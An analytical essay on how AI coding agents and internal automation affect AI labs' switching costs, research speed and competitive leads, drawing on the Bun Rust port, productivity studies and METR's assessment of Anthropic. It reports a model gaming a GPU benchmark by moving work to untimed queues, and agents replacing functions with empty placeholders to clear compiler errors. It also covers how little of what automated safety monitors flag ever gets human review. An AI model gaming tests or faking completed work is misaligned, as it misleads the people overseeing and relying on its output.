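*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a flaw in how it first measured speed. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but the test timed only the main queue. The model learned to move work to other queues, which were not timed. Of 250 kernels, 82 used this trick, which produced an apparent average speed-up of about 18 times. With corrected timing, the average was 3.12 times and the median 1.42, so a few large gains account for much of the average. The median and who checked the test therefore both matter when estimating a lab's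 saving from such results.

A lab that changes chips needs more than working kernels. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips after Chinese authorities encouraged it to adopt them. According to the newspaper's sources, Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept trying to use Huawei's to run the finished model. People in the industry described the Ascend chips as less stable than Nvidia's, with slower connections between chips and weaker software.

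DeepSeek is among the most capable labs at low-level programming and had the chipmaker's staff on site, so a shortage of skilled labour probably isn't the whole explanation. Better coding agents could improve the software, but they could not speed up the physical connections between the chips DeepSeek already had. The attempt also suggests that leaving Nvidia is easier for running a model than for training one.

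### Rewriting a codebase

Google has published the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted migration inside a large company. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov et al., 2025) describes how three developers carried out 39 migrations over twelve months, mainly to replace 32-bit IDs, which were running out, with 64-bit ones. Software located the places that might need changing, a language model proposed edits, and automated builds and tests filtered the edits before people reviewed them. The developers submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, 69% of them written by the model. They estimated that using the model halved the total time spent on the migrations.

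That saving is useful but much smaller than one would expect from the share of edits AI wrote, because people still had to find the right places to edit, handle the difficult cases and get approval from the teams that owned the code.

*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) analyses almost 40,000 code changes made during Google's move from x86 processors to Arm processors, which use a different instruction set. Google's engineers spent much of their time on build and release systems and on tests that had come to depend on the old machines, although they had expected trouble from code tied to x86.

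The largest recent rewrite is of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner started Bun in 2021 in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in managing it kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to rewrite it. Bun would have had no new features, bug fixes or security fixes during that year, so the team had planned to stay with Zig.

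By Sumner's account, a project like Bun was locked into its language until very recently. He writes that the choice had been "a one-way decision."

In May 2026, Sumner ported Bun in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. He has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

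Sumner and Claude began with about three hours of discussion, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, information that Rust requires but Zig code doesn't have to state. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning.

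None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. At one point they got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, and Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The agents then worked through Bun's test suite until every test passed on all six supported platforms. The port used $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original code. Three engineer-years would probably have cost several times as much.

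Two features of the project made it unusually easy to check. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On one platform, the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner also asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old structure and left design improvements for later, so people could compare the two versions side by side.

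The translation still introduced 19 regressions that the team knew of by July. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the program called a function it needed from inside a safety check. Zig ran the call in every build, but Rust removed the check and the call inside it from the released version, so the function ran in debugging builds but not for users.

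The most important objection comes from Kelley (2026), who asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough to approve a million lines that people had not reviewed. Andrew Kelley created Zig, and he had a strained relationship with Bun, which used to donate $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation.

The suite better supports the narrower claim that the new version behaves like the old one in the cases the tests cover. It can't show that either version is correct, and a faithful port copies old bugs. Sumner describes one copied bug that began to crash the program because Rust checks for it. He also says he read a lot of the new code, though one person could not have read all of it closely in 11 days.

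Kelley also disputes the benefits. Sumner reports that the Rust version is 2% to 5% faster and about 20% smaller on Linux and Windows. Kelley replies that Zig supports the optimisation behind the speed gain and that the team could have reduced the size without changing language. If he is right, the port shows that switching now takes little work, but is weaker evidence of how much the switch was worth. He accepts that the port worked and admits he had not expected the technology to be capable of it.

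Users seem to have had few problems with the Rust version. Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its coding product, on 17 June, and Willison (2026), an independent developer, found signs of it in his own installation. Prisma, a software company, ran the same memory test on both versions. The old version passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version stayed near 118 MiB through 4,096. A fault that had frozen database connections also did not recur.

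The stable release came on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). Version 1.4.1 followed two weeks later with fixes for 202 issues (*Bun v1.4.1*, 2026). A day after that, Bun issued another release to repair two regressions, at least one of which came from version 1.4.1 rather than the port. A few months of use is still a short record, though, and errors in rarely used code can take longer to appear.

### Which costs have fallen

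The labour needed to switch has fallen the most, at least when an existing version and a good test suite define the task. Bun is an extreme case because it had an expert supervisor, an unreleased model and an employer that sells the computing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a more ordinary company, though one with unlimited access to commercial coding tools. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests, or sets of changes submitted for inclusion in the main code, from 802 developers.

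By April 2026, each active developer was making 2.09 times as many submissions as in early 2025. Not all of that increase came from AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and removed company-wide trends by using developers at the same company whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave smaller and statistically weak effects, which He et al. think understate a benefit that grows with use. The true size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

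AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the latter gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer repositories also used more modern tools, so age may not be the cause. But a lab's existing design consists largely of older code with years of dependencies, so average productivity gains may overstate how much work AI would save in replacing it. Bun was ported quickly despite its age, perhaps because its tests covered so much of its behaviour.

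The effort needed to review code has not fallen as fast as the effort needed to write it. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Merged changes were no more likely to be undone afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but the rate of reversals would not reveal a design that had become harder to maintain or a flaw that nobody had noticed.

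Open-source AI projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Most of that gap may reflect who uses AI, because it disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors. Review was rarest among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation. Their rate dropped below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

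A lab that skips review when replacing a core component records a lower switching cost, but the rest of the cost comes later. Flaws in training code can be harder to notice than flaws in a web product, which are usually discovered when customers complain. A flaw in training code may only make the next model slightly worse, or change its behaviour in a way that no test covers.

Delays have also shortened, though less than coding time has. Bun's agents finished in 11 days, but the stable release came 98 days after the merge. The team worked on other features for some of that time, so the port did not cause the whole delay. The wait was still short compared with the year users would have gone without improvements.

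Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find a similar difference across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The effect shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan's summary, developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

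Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula shows how strict a limit this is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If both inputs start at 1, doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, and the 26% limit would disappear if AI also took over the human tasks. Sumner's port was a partial step in that direction, because other agents did the review. But as long as people must approve a new design, a lab with a thousand times as many coding agents may not switch much sooner than its rivals.

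Conversion methods cut compute spending by greatly reducing the training needed to replace attention layers, but agents raise it by doing some of the work that engineers were paid to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 a month in nine months, and tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. These sums are small next to an engineer's salary. They matter to a frontier lab mainly because agents and experiments may compete for the same chips.

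The effort needed to replace safety tools is the least certain part of switching. None of these ports required anyone to rebuild the monitors that a lab uses to detect deception, or to show that new ones worked as well. A lab could still have nearly all of this work to do after agents had rewritten every line of its code. Thorough, reusable tests let Bun change languages quickly, and labs with similar tests of a model's behaviour would be best placed to reduce the work.

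## What measurements inside AI labs show

Porting tests show how much AI can save on a single job. Finding out whether such savings make a whole lab faster requires records that only the lab holds. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures from their records in 2026. Most of these figures measure automation, or how much of the work AI does, while far fewer measure acceleration, or how much faster the lab's models improve.

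A lab can automate most of its work and still speed up only a little, because the steps that people perform set a limit on the whole process. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*),

where *p* is the share of the original working time that AI takes over and *k* is how many times faster AI does that part. If AI does half the work instantly, the whole process is only twice as fast. If it does 90% of the work five times as fast, the process is about 3.6 times as fast. The law also gives labs a reason to keep automating. Raising AI's share from 20% to 25% increases the maximum speed-up from 1.25 to 1.33, but raising it from 90% to 95% increases the maximum from 10 to 20.

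### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's broadest measure uses Epoch AI's automation levels (AL). Pistillo and colleagues report that more than 90% of the company's AI R&D is at AL3 or above. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task, but people direct it closely and put the parts together. The share rated AL4, meaning that Claude "leads" the work, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

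Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, as it notes in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. If the models overrated Claude's contributions, both figures would be too high. Overrating would less easily explain the rise between February and August, unless it also increased over those six months.

Even taken at face value, the 26% figure could mean only a modest speedup. If it stood for 26% of the time that research used to take, and Claude did that part instantly, research would be 1.35 times as fast. But some lines of research can speed up more than the average. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI might already lead every task in one line of research while people stay involved in most of the others.

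OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people worked. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November, from OpenAI's sequel, *The Jagged Frontier*. An agent running around the clock completes three agent-workdays a day, so OpenAI had the equivalent of about one such agent for each researcher at work in August and about two in November.

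The newsletter The Rundown AI cautions that running time does not measure useful research. Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and found that success generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The published rates also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which would overstate the agents' success if many of those tasks had failed. *The Jagged Frontier* reports success rates by type of task but not automation levels, so its results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%.

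OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by research activity. In January, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they wrote more of it, monitored training runs much more, and gave much more technical help. Researchers posted less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for help, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

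Google's published results for AlphaEvolve, such as the 0.7% of computing resources it recovered, concern particular systems and don't measure how much of Google's research is done by AI or how much faster its models improve. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets much less of a speed-up than its rivals, because its models are worse at coding and research and its staff probably use them less well. It adds that most of the staff might be using Anthropic's models under a computing deal, which would make the speed-up substantially larger.

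Labs have automated much of the safety monitoring as well. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI, monitors escalate between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions for review. People see more of the agents' work when they use or review it, but very few of them look specifically for signs of misbehaviour.

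### From faster coding to faster research

Engineers at Anthropic each contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. An AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for programs they would never have written by hand.

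Eight times as much code would make research less than eight times as fast, even if every line were as valuable as before. Suppose coding and the rest of a researcher's work matter equally, and the rest stays the same. If output is proportional to the square root of their product, a common assumption in economics, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If the two are poor substitutes, with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human effort, output is multiplied by only 1.26. Researchers also need chips, and if the supply of chips is fixed and research speed rises with the square root of labour, these figures fall to about 1.7 and 1.1.

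*My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar argument. It estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

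For illustration, if the 1.6-fold gain in engineering made all research labour 1.5 times as productive, algorithmic progress would be about 1.22 times as fast under the square-root rule. With algorithms responsible for 70% of progress, overall progress would be about 1.16 times as fast (0.3 + 0.7 × 1.22).

Surveys of staff add another difficulty, because people can work faster without producing proportionally more value. In a survey by METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, people reported that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR expected this difference. Someone might use AI to write three reports in the time one used to take, but the second and third might add little value. On a question about value, the same respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025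 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

The most sharply disputed report of researcher speed-up is Anthropic's fourfold gain, which underlies the growth models' estimate of 9% per ECI point. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI help. The article considers this very unlikely, but says that timelines would be radically shorter if it were true.

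Anthropic has also used staff surveys in its safety case. In February 2026 it argued that its models up to and including Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it, because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

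METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own evaluations had found Opus 4.6 incapable of R&D in key areas. A more lasting criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence.

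Anthropic's view changed over the following months. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to the financial news site Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks. The blogger Zvi reports this figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

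### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might slow it down. It published its assessment on 5 November.

METR had far more information than in May. By its account, which Zvi quotes at length, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on its training efficiency. METR also saw how much the company spent on running agents, which staff the company credited with particular advances, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that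 METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but the companies it works with give it free use of their models.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affect this result. METR included three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration without METR's newer data. Zvi writes that the newer models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate of progress, which someone looking only at public models could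 still argue for.

METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, and the judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

One possible cause of the acceleration was larger training runs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, had suggested that the model might have used more compute than the trend predicted, in which case progress could slow down again. METR saw Anthropic's training figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The published summary gives no similar finding about the compute used for experiments, so having more chips to test ideas could still have contributed.

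METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this figure is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still less important.

Staff also gave much larger estimates of their own gains in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Under the square-root rule, 12 times as much effective labour would make research about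 3.5 times as fast, well above METR's central estimate.

The 80% figure also helps reconcile METR's estimate with Anthropic's. METR compares the present with the past, while Anthropic's August report compared research with AI to research without it. If progress is now 2 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be making the company's progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is close to the upper figure from the code calculation. Both results depend on convenient assumptions, so the agreement may be luck. If progress were 3 times as fast as before, AI would be making it about 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

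Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Pistillo and colleagues report that the company has announced it may soon meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. If the test is a doubling caused by AI, people could disagree about whether a result near 1.7 meets it, especially since AI was already helping somewhat during METR's baseline years.

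METR says it may have overestimated or underestimated the acceleration, according to the German version of its summary, which uncutnews.ch published as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because factors other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world impact grew. AECI is also Anthropic's own index, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that the company optimises more for its internal benchmarks than for independent ones.

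METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Team members also disagreed with each other about parts of the evidence.

The public cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to disclose how much they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should have to. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through the assessment.

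Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

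### What the figures mean for leaders and designs

METR's assessment supports one premise of the compounding-lead prediction, that better models can noticeably speed up the lab that builds them. But a lead grows only if the leader gains more than its followers do, and METR has published an assessment this detailed for only one lab. OpenAI reports that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research but does not estimate by how much.

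The companies' published measures of automation are hard to compare because they count different things. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If all of them ran continuously, they would complete 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. But Anthropic also reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. If the 30,000 include waiting agents, only about 6,000 were working at any moment. Comparing either number with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday also requires knowing how many people were at work in each company's research organisation. Even then, the comparison would not show whose agents did more useful research.

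Current methods could detect only a large difference between labs. In the diffusion model described earlier, with *s* at 2 a year, suppose two labs used to progress at the same speed. If one lab's own research became 1.9 times as fast and the other's 1.5 times, the first would settle into a lead of about 1.3 months. If the second lab had not sped up, the lead would be about 2.8 months. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so the same method applied to a second lab could easily miss a difference like that between 1.9 and 1.5.

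Anthropic redacted the details because it believed other developers could use them. This is a small piece of evidence that at least part of its speed-up comes from methods followers could copy. If so, secrecy helps preserve whatever advantage it has. Google DeepMind might also be getting some of the same advantage from Anthropic's models, if its staff do use them. In that case, a lab's own models would be a poor guide to how automated its research is.

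There is even less evidence about designs. Neither company's published figures divide AI labour between improving the existing design and developing alternatives. OpenAI classifies work by activity, in six phases from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. An agent that writes code for a new architecture therefore falls into the same category as one that tunes the current Transformer. Anthropic's automation levels measure how much people are involved in a task, whatever design it serves. METR saw separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its public findings don't separate work on the existing design from work on alternatives either.

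In one case, OpenAI quickly moved research resources from one model to others. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by about 2%. The labour and chips were evidently not tied to one model. However, OpenAI does not report that the other models used a different architecture, and moving work between similar models is much easier than replacing their common design.

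To measure design turnover, a lab would need to report what share of its agents' work and experimental compute goes to replacing an architecture, training method or toolchain, and how often the replacement reaches a released model. Counting attempts alone could mislead, since agents may test hundreds of alternatives that the lab never adopts. The share of compute would be especially useful because compute is still scarce, and the share would show whether the lab is committing it to alternatives.

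For now, people mostly decide that division. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and Anthropic's staff still direct most of Claude's work. If a lab keeps refining the same architecture today, its agents' preference for familiar methods is at most part of the reason. That could change as agents choose more of the experiments, and measuring the share of code they write or the hours they run would not reveal the change.

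## What the record of leaders and designs shows

Labs keep most internal records private, but their models' release dates and test scores are public. If automation had already lengthened leads or made leaders change more often, these dates and scores might show it. Open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, also show which parts labs have replaced in their designs.

### How the index ranks models

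The most useful record of leaders is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because a single benchmark does not stay informative for long. Models typically reach the top of one within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The index combines more than 50 benchmarks. It gives each model one general capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

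1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

On a benchmark where *D* is 150 and *a* is 0.2, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 98%. A model at 180 would score barely higher than the one at 170, so only a harder benchmark can separate them. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it leaves out models with fewer than four results. Each new batch of results can shift old scores slightly, which matters when two labs are close.

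### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models up to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but a lab keeps the lead when it overtakes its own model.

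Epoch AI published a newer table in September. It also lists 17 record-setting models after GPT-4, though not exactly the same ones. Only nine of them moved the lead to a different lab.

| New leader | Model | Date | Margin over old record (points) | Days until another lab led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 0.3 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 1.1 | 72 |
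| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 6.6 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 2.0 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 2.4 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 2.8 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 2.0 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 0.8 | still ahead in early August |

In each of the other eight records, an OpenAI model beat an earlier OpenAI model. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held the record about 94% of the time, and Google took it twice for a few weeks. The seven-week median is therefore a poor guide to how often the leading company changed.

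The latest change in the table is the least certain. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch's July data, GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front by 161.3 to 161.0, and in the September table Fable 5 leads again by 162.5 to 161.7. Neither model had changed. The current margin equals about three weeks of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year, and each score is uncertain by around three points in either direction. Epoch counts any increase as a new record.

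Two models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, fell just short of Fable 5. The lead then became harder to follow. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on a separate index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's Gemini 4 models then took the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic responded with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Later that month, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second.

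On Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the record has passed from one lab to another 12 times, and the top score is 174. If Globaia counts these changes the same way as the table above, the lead has moved between labs three more times since June.

The labs are so close that which one leads can depend on the test. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 second with 51.4%.

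### Whether automation has changed the pace

METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025, which makes that month a reasonable dividing line. The lead moved to another lab five times in the 20 months before it (from March 2024), or three times a year, and three times in the nine months after it (to July 2026), or four times a year.

Eight events are too few to show a trend. If changes of leader happen at random at a steady rate within each period, the 95% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from about 0.2 to 7. The counts are therefore consistent with leader turnover having fallen by four-fifths or risen sevenfold. Adding Globaia's three extra changes would make six in roughly a year and shift the interval to about 0.5 to 8, which still includes no change.

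Even a clear rise in the number of records could have other explanations. Labs now release models more often and sell versions that use extra computing power on each answer, such as OpenAI's Pro models. Both practices produce more records without any change in how labs do research.

The margins by which labs have taken the lead are slightly more informative. If better AI researchers were already compounding one lab's advantage, successive margins should tend to grow. Apart from o1-mini, no model has taken the lead by more than three points, and the most recent margin is one of the smallest. This counts against rapid compounding up to mid-2026, at least among released models.

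### How far behind the followers are

The same table shows how long OpenAI's rivals took to catch up. After each of OpenAI's ten records, from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, another lab released a model with an equal or higher score within 42 to 216 days, with a median of about three and a half months. The median was 117 days for the six records set before November 2025 and 104 days for the four set after it, so OpenAI's lead in days over its nearest rival shows no sign of lengthening. The ten intervals are not independent, though, because four of them ended with the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

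Open-weight developers follow at a similar distance. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 analysis put the lag at three months.

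Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because at 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Records arrive in jumps, so the size of the gap depends on whether one measures it in months or in points, and a change from three months to four could easily come from the timing of a few releases.

The lag is similar for a newer model. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, on 16 July 2026. A closed model had first exceeded that score 4.4 months earlier, on 5 March. Allowing for the uncertainty in Kimi K3's own score, the lag could be between 2.8 and 7.1 months. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind the leader, compared with an earlier average gap of 8.

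Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so their models could be further behind than their scores suggest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Abilities that public benchmarks cover less thoroughly may spread more slowly, or their scores may be harder to inflate.

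Followers also reach a given score with much less computing power. In its July data, Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 0.3 points of GPT-5's score eight and a half months later and used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh as many. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the operations.

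These comparisons are rough, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. The differences they show also have several causes. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, waiting three months should cut the training compute needed by only about a quarter, and even a tenfold yearly gain would cut it by less than half. The rest of DeepSeek's saving must have other causes. DeepSeek may have started with a more efficient design, learned from other models' outputs, or done better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. The figures also exclude failed experiments, which a follower can avoid if it already knows what works.

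### How methods and abilities spread

A large lead can disappear quickly, as it did with reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the model was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other lab, a gap equal to more than six months of progress at the later pace. DeepSeek-R1 came within 3 points of o1 in January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within 1 point in February, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it at the end of March.

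OpenAI had revealed that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, but not how it had done it. Knowing that an approach works helps a follower decide which experiments to use its chips on, even without the details. DeepSeek then published a working recipe in its report on R1. A leader's secrecy therefore protects a method only until somebody else finds it and has a reason to share it. Companies that are behind often have a reason, since open releases attract users and staff.

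Staff who leave a lab can also take its methods with them. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced the start-up Thinking Machines in February 2025. In July 2026, one of its first models matched GPT-5's score, 11 months after GPT-5 came out. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from the founders' experience and how much from published work.

Distillation copies abilities by training a follower's model on a stronger model's answers. In its published R1 report, DeepSeek describes training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Those models became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own.

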